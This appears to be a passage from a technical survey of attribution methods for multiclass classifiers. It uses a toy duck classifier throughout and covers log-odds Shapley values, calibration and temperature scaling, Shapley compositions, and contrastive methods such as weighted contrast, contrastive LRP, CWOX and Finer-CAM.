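A probability near zero or one hardly responds to changes in the evidence, an effect called saturation. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, describes a case in which two redundant cues support the same answer. Removing one cue lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, which cuts the odds from about 90:1 to about 16:1. The probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943, so an attribution of the probability would show a loss of just 0.046. In the middle of the range, the same drop of 1.7 in log-odds, from 0.85 to −0.85, would take the probability from 0.70 to 0.30. The slope of the probability with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of one half and 0.011 at 0.989.

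Delaunay studied typed decision models, language models that return a probability for each answer in a fixed list instead of writing text. Given an invented emergency-room note about a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, one of these models returned a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care. Deleting any single word changed this probability by less than 0.01, because the remaining signs of a stroke were enough to keep it high. Ranking words by these changes put "glasses", "arrived" and "insistence" among the top five.

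Shapley values work better because they also measure a word's effect when other words are missing. Delaunay estimated them with KernelSHAP, which fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs for many combinations of words. With the probability as the target, the top three words were "slurred", "ambulance" and "sudden". With the log-odds as the target, they were "droop", "slurred" and "sudden", all of which describe the stroke.

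Log-odds Shapley values can be calculated for the duck photo too:

| | Duck | Goose | Gull | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | +0.251 | +0.280 | −1.000 | −0.469 |
| Grass | −0.637 | +1.143 | −1.060 | −0.554 |
| Green head | +0.500 | −0.357 | −0.221 | −0.078 |

The log-odds of duck are the duck logit minus the log of the sum of the other classes' exponentiated logits. The green head changes only the duck logit, so its value for duck is its weight, 0.5, whatever else is in the photo. The bill adds 1 to the gull logit and 2 to each of the others, so it lowers the log-odds of gull by exactly 1. The rows no longer add up to zero, because the log-odds of three classes do not have a constant sum. Log-odds remove the effect of saturation but not the competition between classes, so the green head still has negative values for goose and gull.

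Log-odds are also very sensitive to small changes in probabilities near zero. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.91. Delaunay's version limits probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999, because log-odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 0 or 1. Combinations of words with a probability near zero can still have a disproportionate influence on the regression. On one set of yes-or-no questions where the probabilities weren't saturated, the log-odds version scored 0.497 on a measure of how well the attributions identified influential words, compared with 0.563 for KernelSHAP on probabilities and 0.569 for LIME.

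Across six decision models, explaining log-odds was neither significantly better nor significantly worse than explaining probabilities on ordinary text. The choice mattered more when Delaunay planted rules in the instructions, such as "answer *immediate* if the note contains either of these two code words", and tested whether interactions between pairs of words revealed the rule. Log-odds raised the share of rules recovered from 88% to 98% when either word was enough, because these rules push the probability close to one, where log-odds help. They lowered the share from 100% to 91% when both words were necessary, because the probability stays near zero until the second word arrives, and the logarithm magnifies meaningless differences there.

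The log-probability also saturates, but only when the probability is near one. Its gradient is (1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds, so the two are almost equal for a class with a small probability. For a class with a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the log-probability is a hundredth of the gradient of the log-odds. This factor does not change the ranking of the features at a single input, but it can change the ranking when a method adds up gradients from several predictions.

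Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found this problem in a related task, tracing a language model's answer back to the training documents responsible for that answer. They trained models on invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible. The usual cross-entropy loss gave little weight to words the model predicted confidently, even when those words stated the fact. In one setting, a simple gradient method found 1% of the responsible documents with cross-entropy and 35% with log-odds. Using log-odds and keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document raised this to 100%.

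### Classes with tiny probabilities

In a 1,000-class classifier, most classes have probabilities close to zero. By the formula from the previous section, the gradient of such a class's probability is p_c multiplied by the difference between its logit gradient and the average logit gradient over all classes, so every attribution based on this gradient shrinks along with p_c. Many plotting programs rescale each heat map to fill the colour range, which makes the map of a class with probability 0.0001 look as vivid as that of the most probable class. Printing the probability and the scale next to each map would keep readers from assuming that the attributions are equally large.

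The content of such a map can also mislead. Suppose the duck classifier had a fourth class, "teapot", with a weight of zero for every feature. Its logit would be 0 and its probability 0.018. Input times gradient would give the bill, the grass and the green head negative values for "teapot" because all three features support birds, and the bill's value would be the largest in magnitude. When one class has nearly all the probability, the average in the formula is close to that class's logit gradient. The map of an irrelevant class is then roughly the winning class's logit map with the signs reversed and the values scaled down.

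Using log-odds or log-probabilities makes the numbers larger but does not make them evidence about teapots. These scales are more useful when the class with the tiny probability is the true one. A feature that raises that probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 multiplies it by ten, which could be an important clue in a badly misclassified image, even though the predicted class stays the same.

### When two labels share the same evidence

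A class can also have a low probability because another label means much the same thing. Suppose the duck classifier had an extra class, "mallard", with the same weights as "duck". Both logits would be 3.0 for the photo, and the probabilities would be 0.264 for duck, 0.264 for mallard, 0.436 for goose and 0.036 for gull. Duck's probability would fall from 0.359 to 0.264, although the photo and the duck logit would be unchanged. The classifier would still predict "goose", even though duck and mallard would have a combined probability of 0.528.

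Adding "mallard" also changes the attributions. With the original three classes, removing the green head lowers the probability of "duck" by 0.105. With "mallard" included, removing it lowers that probability by only 0.062, because the green head supports both classes. The attribution can even change sign. If the green head had a weight of 1.5 for "mallard", which is plausible because male mallards have green heads, its presence would lower the probability of "duck" from 0.202 to 0.182. An explanation of "duck" would then show the green head as evidence against that class, because the classifier had learned a more specific name for the bird.

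When several labels mean the same for the purpose at hand, the remedy is to add up their probabilities and explain the sum. With a linear method, the attributions for "duck or mallard" are the sum of those for the two classes. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which explains classifiers of financial text, uses the same linearity to subtract one class's Shapley values from another's. The log-odds of two classes do not add up to the log-odds of the combined class, which have to be calculated from the combined probability.

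Merging labels can also invalidate other numbers that come with a prediction. Delaunay gives the example of a model with probabilities of 0.40 for "entailment" and 0.30 each for "neutral" and "contradiction", when the task is only to decide whether one sentence entails another. The two negative answers add up to 0.60, so the correct reading of the output is "no entailment". The software also returned a "confidence" of 0.10, which was the largest of the three original probabilities rescaled by the formula (p_max − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), where K is the number of classes. After merging, this confidence score was worse than the combined probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones in all seven models.

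### Calibration and temperature

An attribution explains the number a model computed, which may differ from how often such predictions are right. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 36% of the photos it gives a duck probability of 0.36 should show ducks. If only 20% did, the attributions for the duck photo would still add up to the change from 0.333 to 0.359, so an attribution can be complete even when the probability is badly calibrated.

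The most common correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. Developers usually choose the T that minimises the cross-entropy loss on labelled examples not used in training. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that a higher temperature makes a classifier's distribution more uncertain, and that temperature scaling is the only linear transformation of the logits that never changes the predicted class. Temperature scaling can also be done without the logits, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one.

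The explanation may change even though the predicted class stays the same. With T = 2, the duck photo's probabilities become 0.377 for duck, 0.484 for goose and 0.139 for gull. The table compares the Shapley values for the probability of duck.

| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | +0.058 | +0.041 |
| Grass | −0.145 | −0.054 |
| Green head | +0.112 | +0.057 |

Scaling changes the most important feature from the grass, which counts against the duck, to the green head, which counts in its favour. Scaling only halves the weights, so an attribution of the logit would rank the features the same way before and after. A comparison of two models' probability attributions may therefore partly reflect how each developer set the temperature.

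The effect on a single class also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) points out that two inputs with the same top probability can have different top probabilities after temperature scaling. With T = 2, a distribution of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 becomes 0.41, 0.29 and 0.29, while one of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 becomes 0.47, 0.46 and 0.07.

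Methods that alter the input have a further problem because they need probabilities for inputs unlike any in the training data. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, measured calibration on images with parts blanked out or blurred, and on tables with some values replaced by averages. Ordinary temperature scaling, which uses only unaltered examples, sometimes worsened calibration on altered ones. For one vision transformer, it increased the largest calibration error from 0.262 to 0.306.

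Decker and colleagues propose ReCalX, which groups altered inputs by the share of features changed and fits a separate temperature for each group. This reduced the transformer's largest error to 0.008. ReCalX also improved the choice of important features in a test on electricity-market data. When they removed the three features with the highest Shapley values and retrained the model, its loss rose by 33% with ReCalX and 24% without it.

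ReCalX keeps the classes in the same order for every altered input. Its probabilities still add up to one, so the zero-sum rule still holds. But it uses different temperatures for different altered inputs, so the explanation describes a corrected version of the model. This is reasonable for learning which features carry information about the true class, but less reasonable for finding out why the deployed model computed a particular number. No one can check whether the prediction for a single misclassified photo is calibrated, because calibration is a property of groups of predictions. Decker and colleagues can only bound how far an individual explanation is likely to be from the one a perfectly calibrated model would give.

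### Shapley compositions

Explaining each class separately makes it hard to see how a feature changed the distribution as a whole, and the separate results may be inconsistent with each other. If we start from the baseline and add only the bill's log-odds Shapley values, the duck photo's probabilities become 0.391, 0.398 and 0.155, which add up to only 0.94. *Explaining a Probabilistic Prediction on the Simplex with Shapley Compositions* (Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by giving each feature a whole probability distribution as its attribution.

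The set of all probability distributions over a fixed list of classes is called a simplex. With three classes it is a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one class. Ordinary addition can lead out of the triangle, so Noé and colleagues use a geometry developed by the statistician John Aitchison, with its own versions of the basic operations:

- To add two distributions, multiply their probabilities class by class and rescale the results to sum to one. Adding the uniform distribution changes nothing, so it plays the role of zero.
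- To multiply a distribution by a number α, raise each probability to the power α and rescale. This is temperature scaling with T = 1/α.
- To measure lengths and angles, use an inner product built from log-ratios: ⟨x, y⟩ = (1/2D) Σ_i Σ_j log(x_i/x_j) log(y_i/y_j), where D is the number of classes.

A Shapley composition is a Shapley value calculated with these operations, so it averages changes in the whole distribution instead of in one number. Noé and colleagues prove that it is the only attribution in this geometry that meets three of the usual Shapley requirements: it is linear in the model, it gives features with identical effects the same contribution, and its contributions together lead exactly from the average prediction to the actual one.

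In the duck example, adding a feature always multiplies the classes' exponentials by the same factors, so the order makes no difference. Each feature's composition is the softmax of its weights:

| | Duck | Goose | Gull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 |
| Grass | 0.231 | 0.629 | 0.140 |
| Green head | 0.452 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| **Product, rescaled** | **0.359** | **0.592** | **0.049** |

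The product gives the classifier's probabilities because the baseline is uniform. Only the ratios within a row carry information. The rows show that the bill does not separate duck from goose but makes both more likely relative to gull, and that the green head has no effect on the choice between goose and gull. The green head's lack of effect was hard to see from its values of −0.081 and −0.031. The grass moves the distribution the most, since its composition has a length of 1.08, compared with 0.82 for the bill and 0.41 for the green head.

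Changing the temperature multiplies every composition by the same number, so their directions and relative lengths stay the same. Saturation is no longer a problem either, because the geometry uses log-ratios. But unlikely classes now count as much as likely ones. Along the direction that favours duck equally over both other classes, the bill and the green head each contribute +0.41, and the grass contributes −0.20. The bill contributes this much because it separates duck from gull, even though gull was never a likely class. With 1,000 classes, differences between hundreds of irrelevant ones could dominate a feature's length.

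When there are three or four classes, a plot can show each composition as an arrow. For three classes, Noé and colleagues use the flat coordinates (1/√2) log(p_1/p_2) and √(2/3) log(√(p_1 p_2)/p_3), in which the special addition becomes ordinary addition of arrows. They applied this to a flower that an iris classifier had correctly identified as *versicolor*. Petal width and length had the longest arrows (1.27 and 1.02, against 0.36 and 0.28 for the sepal measurements). The arrow for petal length had almost no component in the direction of *virginica*, another of the three species.

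Ten classes require nine coordinates, so the viewer must choose which comparisons to plot. For handwritten digits, Noé and colleagues plotted 0 against 6 on one axis and 1 against the group of 7 and 8 on the other. Because such comparisons use the geometric mean of a group's probabilities instead of their sum, they do not solve the problem of duplicate labels. When "duck" and "mallard" each have a probability of 0.264, their geometric mean is also 0.264, although their combined probability is 0.528. The method also becomes slow with many features, and its estimation procedure assumes that features are independent. The published examples are small demonstrations and do not test whether people can read the plots.

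### One table of weights for all classes

LIPEx, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, extends LIME to all classes at once. It fits a small model, softmax(Wz), where z records which features are present and W is a table with a row for each class and a column for each feature. It first takes the five most important features for each class and combines these lists, so that every feature on the combined list gets a weight for every class. It then adjusts W until the small model's distributions match the classifier's on 1,000 altered inputs, measuring the mismatch by the squared Hellinger distance:

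H²(p, q) = ½ Σ_c (√p_c − √q_c)²

The weights in W act on logits, so adding the same number to a whole column would leave the small model's probabilities unchanged. LIPEx resolves this ambiguity with a penalty on large weights, which favors the smallest weights that give the same probabilities. Those weights sum to zero in each column, so the zero-sum rule applies here too, this time because of the penalty. For the duck classifier, the weights for grass would be the same as after subtracting their average (−0.17, +0.83 and −0.67), apart from some shrinkage due to the penalty. Each weight measures a feature's effect relative to its average effect over all the classes in the table, so adding or removing a class can change every weight in the column.

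Zhu and colleagues tested LIPEx on text and image classifiers by deleting the features it ranked highest for the predicted class. Deleting five words changed the prediction for 92% of newsgroup posts and 80% of short texts labelled by emotion, compared with 90% and 75% for LIME. LIPEx took 41 seconds per newsgroup post and LIME on all classes took 113, partly because LIME used five times as many altered texts.

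These deletions test only the row of the predicted class. Another experiment provides more evidence about the other rows by checking whether the small model could predict which class the classifier would choose after the deletion. The small model was right for 80% to 90% of examples after one deletion and for about 70% after five. The table is a fairly good guide to which class the classifier will choose when the evidence for its original prediction is removed, but it becomes less reliable as the input moves further from the original. A large table is also hard to read, since with 20 classes the combined list can contain up to 100 features.

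### Explanations with calibrated probabilities

Calibrated Explanations is a method and software library that corrects the probabilities before explaining them. Löfström, Löfström and Johansson (2024), in *Calibrated Explanations for Multi-Class*, extended it from two classes to any number. For each class in turn, they treat that class as positive and all the others as negative, and fit a calibrator called Venn-Abers to labelled examples that the model did not train on. The calibrator makes two estimates, one assuming that the new example belongs to the class and one assuming that it doesn't. The results form an interval from p_low to p_high, which the method condenses into a single probability:

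p = p_high / (1 − p_low + p_high)

For example, an interval of 0.30 to 0.40 for duck would give a probability of 0.364. To find a feature's importance, the method replaces the feature's value with others, averages the resulting calibrated probabilities, and subtracts this average from the original probability. Doing the same with the ends of the interval gives a range for each importance. A narrow range around −0.15 for grass would be better evidence against duck than a range from −0.35 to +0.05. None of the other methods in this section distinguishes between these cases.

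Löfström and colleagues note that the calibrator's guarantees for its intervals apply to the original example but not to its altered versions, which may not resemble the calibration data. Because the method calibrates each class separately, the classes' probabilities may not add up to one. A feature's importances across all the classes may therefore not sum to zero, and any remainder may come from the calibrators instead of the classifier.

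*Fast Calibrated Explanations* (2024) describes the multiclass explanation as a comparison between the most probable class after calibration and all the others combined. According to the Calibrated Explanations documentation page *Classification (Binary & Multiclass)*, the library still explains the predicted class by default, but an option returns one explanation per class. Anyone studying a misclassification needs that option to get an explanation for the true class. They should also check which class the default explanation concerns, because calibration can change which class is most probable. If calibration moved the duck photo from "goose" to "duck", the default explanation would give reasons for "duck", while the uncalibrated classifier would still predict "goose".

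## Why this class rather than that one

The log-odds compare a class with all the others together. Someone looking at the misclassified duck photo may want to know something narrower, such as why the classifier chose "goose" rather than "duck". Philosophers would call "goose" the fact, the outcome that needs explaining, and "duck" the foil, the alternative that didn't happen. A good answer cites something that counts more towards one class than the other. The bill counts equally towards both, so it cannot explain why the classifier chose "goose" over "duck".

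Papers on classifiers often justify contrastive explanations by claiming that people who ask "why?" have a specific alternative, or foil, in mind. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) cites Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) and two later works for this view. One of the later works, a review by Tim Miller (2019), covers more than 250 papers in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. According to *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023), Miller found that people prefer explanations of why A happened rather than B to explanations of A alone.

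That is evidence that people prefer contrast, but it doesn't establish that they always have a foil in mind, or which one. Wang and Wang take the foil to be every other class. Xie and colleagues found five choices in earlier work: all other classes together, any single other class, the second most probable class, a class picked by the user, and the prediction of a smaller model. Some questions need no foil. Someone who suspects that the classifier relied on the grass rather than the bird only wants to know which parts of the image count towards "goose". The case for contrast is more convincing for misclassifications, where the label is an obvious foil.

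### Three ways to subtract the rivals

A contrastive explanation of class c starts with the attributions of its logit and subtracts those of its rivals. Let A_i(z_c) be the attribution of feature i when the target is the logit of class c, and let C be the number of classes. Wang and Wang distinguish three versions:

- **Mean contrast** subtracts the average over all other classes: A_i(z_c) − (1/(C − 1)) Σ_{s≠c} A_i(z_s).
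- **Strongest-rival contrast** subtracts the attribution of a single class r, the one with the highest logit apart from c: A_i(z_c) − A_i(z_r).
- **Weighted contrast**, their own proposal, subtracts a weighted average: A_i(z_c) − Σ_{s≠c} α_s A_i(z_s), where α_s = exp(z_s) / Σ_{k≠c} exp(z_k).

The weight α_s is a softmax over the rivals alone. It equals p_s / (1 − p_c), the rival's share of the probability that class c did not get. When the explained class is duck, goose has a weight of 0.924 and gull has 0.076.

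| | Duck logit | Against the mean | Against goose | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 2 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.076 |
| Grass | 0.5 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.886 |
| Green head | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| **Sum** | **3.0** | **+0.75** | **−0.5** | **−0.310** |

The grass counts against the duck in all three contrasts but in its favour in the plain logit. The contrasts also avoid the problem of shift invariance, because the same amount added to every logit cancels in the subtraction.

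The mean contrast explains how far a class's logit lies above the average logit. It equals that difference times C/(C − 1) for C classes, which for the duck is 1.5 × (3.0 − 2.5) = 0.75. Every rival counts equally, however improbable, so the result depends heavily on the list of classes. Suppose the duck classifier had 197 more classes whose logits didn't depend on any of the three features. The mean contrast would then be 1.985 for the bill and 0.49 for the grass, almost the same as the plain logit attributions, so the grass would again look like evidence for "duck". Wang and Wang saw this with a classifier of 200 bird species, whose mean-contrast maps were almost identical to ordinary Grad-CAM maps.

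The strongest-rival contrast explains the log ratio of two probabilities, because z_c − z_r = log(p_c / p_r). For duck and goose this is log(0.359/0.592) = −0.5, the sum of the column. No other class affects it. The same subtraction works for two candidate tokens of a language model.

For gradients, the weighted contrast explains the log-odds of a class against all others. Differentiating those log-odds, z_c − log Σ_{s≠c} exp(z_s), gives ∇z_c − Σ_{s≠c} α_s∇z_s, and multiplying this by p_c(1 − p_c) gives the gradient of the probability. For grass, this is −0.886 × 0.230 = −0.204, the value that input times gradient gave for the duck probability. Wang and Wang prove that this proportionality holds for gradients, Grad-CAM without its final clipping and several other methods. A single backward pass from the probability is therefore enough, without computing a separate map for each rival.

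The equivalence does not hold for integrated gradients, because the weights α_s change along the path from the baseline. The duck's log-odds rose by 0.114 from the baseline to the photo, but the weighted column adds up to −0.310. Integrated gradients of the log-odds gives the bill +0.246, the grass −0.631 and the green head +0.5, which add up to 0.114.

Wang and Wang argue that integrated gradients with a zero baseline reduces to input times gradient in certain networks without constant terms. This is true of those networks' logits but not of their probabilities. The duck classifier also has no constant terms, but the two methods gave different attributions for its duck probability.

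### Turning an 8 into a 3

In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) tested their method DeepLIFT with an early form of class comparison, using it to choose which pixels to erase from a handwritten digit to turn it into another. DeepLIFT works backwards through a network to explain how its activations differ from those for a reference input. Their network recognised 99.2% of the test digits correctly, and the reference was a blank image.

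For each pixel in an image of an 8, one experiment subtracted the pixel's attribution for "3" from its attribution for "8". It then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), and measured how far the network's output shifted from 8 toward 3. If the pixels were ranked by their attribution for "8" alone, the erased pixels would include strokes that the two digits share, and the image would look less like a 3 too.

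A version of DeepLIFT did better on this test than the other backward methods, and integrated gradients did about as well as input times gradient. Lundberg and Lee reused the test to argue that attributions closer to Shapley values are better for choosing pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret repeated it with a different network in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019). The log-odds moved by an average of 11.9 for plain gradients, 10.8 for integrated gradients and 1.4 for random pixels. Their method, FullGrad, normally takes the absolute values of its attributions, which mixes evidence for a class with evidence against it before the subtraction. It scored 8.3 this way and 12.9 when it kept the signs.

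Results varied much more between images than between methods, with a spread of about 18 to 21 around every average except the one for random pixels. The test therefore shows that attributions beat random choice on average, but it does little to rank the good methods. It also suits only some pairs of digits, because erasing can remove the left-hand strokes of an 8 but cannot add them to a 3.

### Contrast in relevance propagation

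Photographs of two objects show why an explanation needs to contrast one class with another. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to pictures containing both zebras and elephants. The maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" were almost the same, and each highlighted both animals.

Contrastive LRP builds an artificial class called "non-zebra". It spreads the zebra's score evenly over all the other classes and propagates it back to the pixels to produce a map. Subtracting this map from the ordinary zebra map and setting negative values to zero leaves mainly the zebra. A second version, which represents "non-zebra" by reversing the signs of the zebra's weights in the last layer, produced similar results.

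This differs slightly from the mean contrast, because each rival passes back an equal part of the zebra's score rather than its own score. In the duck example, the duck neuron would start with a relevance of 3.0, and goose and gull with −1.5 each. The bill is the only evidence for the gull, so it would receive all of the gull's −1.5. The final values would be −0.36 for the bill, −0.14 for the grass and +0.5 for the green head. The mean contrast gives the bill +0.5, so the two methods give it opposite signs here.

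Gu and colleagues also tested the method on 50,000 ImageNet photos. They covered the most relevant point of each true-class map with a 9-by-9-pixel patch of average colour and measured how much the true class's activation fell. In the VGG16 network, it fell by 0.371 with ordinary LRP and by 0.384 and 0.391 with the two contrastive versions. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method without any contrast, did better, with a fall of 0.448. This measure leaves out the other classes' activations, so it is a poor test of whether a map separates two classes. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that contrastive LRP still produces similar maps for similar classes.

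Equal weighting explains part of that weakness. With 1,000 classes, a close rival receives only 1/999 of the subtraction, the same as a class unrelated to the picture. In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019) instead weight the rivals by their probabilities. They start the propagation from the derivative of softmax, so the three neurons in the duck example begin with 0.230 for duck, −0.213 for goose and −0.017 for gull. The bill then gets +0.014, the grass −0.053 and the green head +0.038, the same signs as in the weighted contrast.

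The most useful experiment tested explanations of the second most probable class, which is often a second object in the photo. It covered the point each method rated most relevant with a patch one to nine pixels across. At every patch size, covering the point chosen by the softmax-weighted method lowered this class's probability the most. With ordinary LRP or a random point, the probability rose, presumably because the patch covered part of the dominant object and so reduced the evidence for the most probable class. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, was slightly better for the true class when patches were five pixels or larger, but did worse than both contrastive methods for the second most probable class.

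Iwana and colleagues report that the softmax weighting also produces poor maps when the object fills the whole image or is only a minor part of it, as with "chocolate sauce" in a photo of other food. In such cases the subtracted classes can outweigh the class being explained.

### Testing the weighted contrast

Wang and Wang tested whether their maps pick out regions that decide between the two most likely classes. They trained VGG-16 networks to make fine distinctions within five photo collections, of birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars. They tested only photos whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1, so that both classes were plausible. For each of the two classes, they computed one Grad-CAM map for the logit and another for the weighted contrast, keeping the negative cells in both.

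They then blurred everything except the regions that the map marked as positive for a class, ran the network again, and measured that class's relative probability, which is its share of the two classes' combined probability. If the map was right, this share should rise. Keeping only the negative regions should lower it.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment for the 200 bird species with their own code. The table shows the relative probability of the second class in both studies.

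| | Before blurring | Logit map | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive regions kept, 2022 | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 |
| Negative regions kept, 2022 | 0.290 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Positive regions kept, 2025 | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Negative regions kept, 2025 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

In the original study, the logit map showed almost nothing about why the classifier preferred one class to the other. The second class gained slightly more from the regions the map marked as negative than from those it marked as positive. With the weighted contrast, the positive regions were enough to make the second class clearly the more likely, and the negative regions made it unlikely. The weighted contrast also did better on the other four collections. For food, the second class rose from 0.286 to 0.669 with the logit map and to 0.888 with the weighted contrast. Replacing the hidden regions with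 black or with average colours changed the results little.

The reproduction matched the original numerical results well, but not the heat maps. Negative areas were much larger in the new maps than in the originals, and for ordinary Grad-CAM they were larger than the positive areas in all the images shown. The original paper claimed the reverse. Eriksson and colleagues suspect the discrepancy comes from how the two teams drew the maps, but could not confirm this because the original paper does not describe its drawing procedure.

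They also found errors in the description of another experiment, which nudged every pixel slightly in the direction indicated by an explanation. The published formula was wrong, and the pixels had moved by up to three times as much as the paper stated. The main finding held after these corrections. Nudges based on the weighted and strongest-rival contrasts raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy, while nudges based on plain logits and the mean contrast mainly raised the logit.

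Eriksson and colleagues make a more basic objection, that such results are unsurprising. Every measure depends on class probabilities, and the weighted contrast explains the probability, so it should beat an explanation of the logit. The experiments do not settle which quantity a user should want explained. Their less obvious finding is that a coarse 14-by-14 map based on the slope at a single image can find regions that reverse the order of two classes once the rest of the image is blurred.

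The advantage also depends on the top two classes having similar probabilities. When the second class had a probability below 0.1, and typically close to zero, keeping the first class's positive regions left the first class's relative probability at 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the weighted contrast. When no other class is likely, the first class's weights α_s may be spread over many unlikely classes whose maps partly cancel.

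When a classifier makes a confident mistake, the weighted contrast for the true class is almost the same as a direct comparison with the predicted class. For example, if the true class is "duck" but the classifier gave "goose" a probability of 0.98 and "duck" 0.01, goose would hold 99% of the weight in the explanation of "duck". Eriksson and colleagues suggest comparing those two classes in such cases but leave the experiment to future work.

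### Explaining several leading classes together

Strongest-rival maps for the top two classes are identical except that their signs are reversed. In the duck example, the explanation of goose against duck is 0 for the bill, +1 for the grass and −0.5 for the green head, while the explanation of duck against goose is 0, −1 and +0.5. This is correct, since both maps compare the same two classes, but the second map adds no information.

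The weighted contrast for goose is +0.119, +1.060 and −0.440. These values are close to those for duck with the signs reversed, except that the bill's value is positive for both classes because the bill favours each of them over gull. This exception disappears as gull's probability approaches zero.

When a classifier has more than two leading classes, comparing each one with all the rest can mix up unrelated questions. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a network given a photo of musicians' instruments returned cello (0.839), acoustic guitar (0.081), banjo (0.036), violin (0.021) and electric guitar (0.008). Cello and violin were candidate labels for an object on the right, and the other three were candidates for an object on the left. Comparing "cello" with everything else would mostly locate the object on the right, without explaining why the network scored "cello" above "violin".

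The CWOX (contrastive whole-output explanation) method first runs the classifier on a large set of images and groups classes that often appear together among the leading classes for an image. For a new image, it compares the groups with one another and then compares the classes within each group. A group's probability is the sum of its classes' probabilities, which also works for duplicate labels such as "duck" and "mallard". When CWOX compared "cello" with "violin" in the photo of instruments, the bottom of the body supported "cello" and the middle of the strings supported "violin".

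Xie and colleagues tested the maps on 10,000 ImageNet photos by deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring the drop in a score. The score falls when the explained class loses probability or its rivals in the group gain it. They divided the drop by a penalty for highlighting large areas. With Grad-CAM maps of the network ResNet50, the average result was 0.082 for CWOX, 0.070 for a single-stage comparison with all other leading classes, and 0.068 for separate maps without contrast.

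A user study also tested whether people could use the maps. Participants saw a photo, two heat maps and two easily confused labels, and had to match each map to its label. The study had 60 postgraduates from a machine-learning course and 60 first-year undergraduates without such training. Each person saw only one kind of map.

| Share of correct matches | Separate maps | Earlier contrastive method | CWOX |
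|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduates | 45% | 57% | 83% |
| Undergraduates | 40% | 51% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50%, so separate maps were useless for this task. The CWOX maps were much better, but part of their advantage may come from how the method constructs them. When a group has two classes, the method subtracts each map from the other and sets negative pixels to zero, so the two resulting maps can never highlight the same pixel. The task also favors maps that agree with what people expect. In one example, the map for "ambulance" highlighted a red cross, and most people would make that match whether or not the network relied on the cross. The deletion test provides separate evidence that the maps show what the network relied on.

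### A different foil gives a different answer

The duck's strongest rival is the goose, but a user could also ask why the duck scored higher than the gull:

| | Duck against goose | Duck against gull |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | 0 | +1 |
| Grass | −1 | +0.5 |
| Green head | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| **Sum** | **−0.5** | **+2.0** |

Changing the foil turns grass from the main evidence against "duck" into evidence for it, and the bill goes from irrelevant to most important. Neither answer is wrong, but an explanation headed "evidence for duck" would mislead unless it named the foil, and whoever picks the foil could make the grass count for or against "duck".

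The same thing happens in real networks. *CASE* (2025), which proposes a contrastive method, shows an image for which the ordinary Grad-CAM maps of the top two classes were nearly identical. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies strongest-rival contrast to Grad-CAM to find the small details that separate similar species. In one of its examples, a bird's blue body supports both "blue grosbeak" and "Grandala", so both classes' maps highlight the body, while the contrast highlights the wings, whose colour differs. For a photo of an Andean siskin, the contrast highlighted the wing, the head or the back as each of the three most similar species in turn served as the foil.

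Finer-CAM's target is z_c − γz_d, where d is a similar class and γ sets the strength of the comparison. By default γ is 0.6, and the final map averages comparisons with the three most similar classes. The method combines the gradients first and clips negative cells at the end, because subtracting two already clipped maps gave noisy results. Clipping first can also lose evidence. If a region lowers the duck logit by 1 and the goose logit by 2, it favours duck over goose by 1, but it would be zero in both clipped maps and so in their difference.

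Using a γ below 1 brings back the problem with raw logits. With γ = 0.6, the contrast between duck and goose is +0.8 for the bill, −0.4 for the grass and +0.5 for the green head, so the bill appears most important even though it has no effect on this choice. Adding 10 to the bill's weight for every class would raise its value by another 4 without changing any probability. Setting γ to 0.6 may give pleasing maps that still show the whole bird, but only γ = 1 gives a contrast determined by the classifier's probabilities.

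Zhang, Gu and colleagues masked the top 5% of pixels and measured how much more probability the true class lost than its most similar rival. On a collection of 525 bird species, this relative drop was 0.174 for ordinary Grad-CAM and 0.192 for Finer-CAM's averaged contrast. A contrast with the second-ranked class alone scored highest, at 0.198, but the measure uses that same class as the rival. A contrast with the third-ranked class scored 0.178, and one with the fourth scored 0.174, the same as Grad-CAM, which suggests that a contrast with one rival does little to explain why the classifier rejected another. On the usual deletion test, which follows only the true class, Finer-CAM and Grad-CAM were almost equal.

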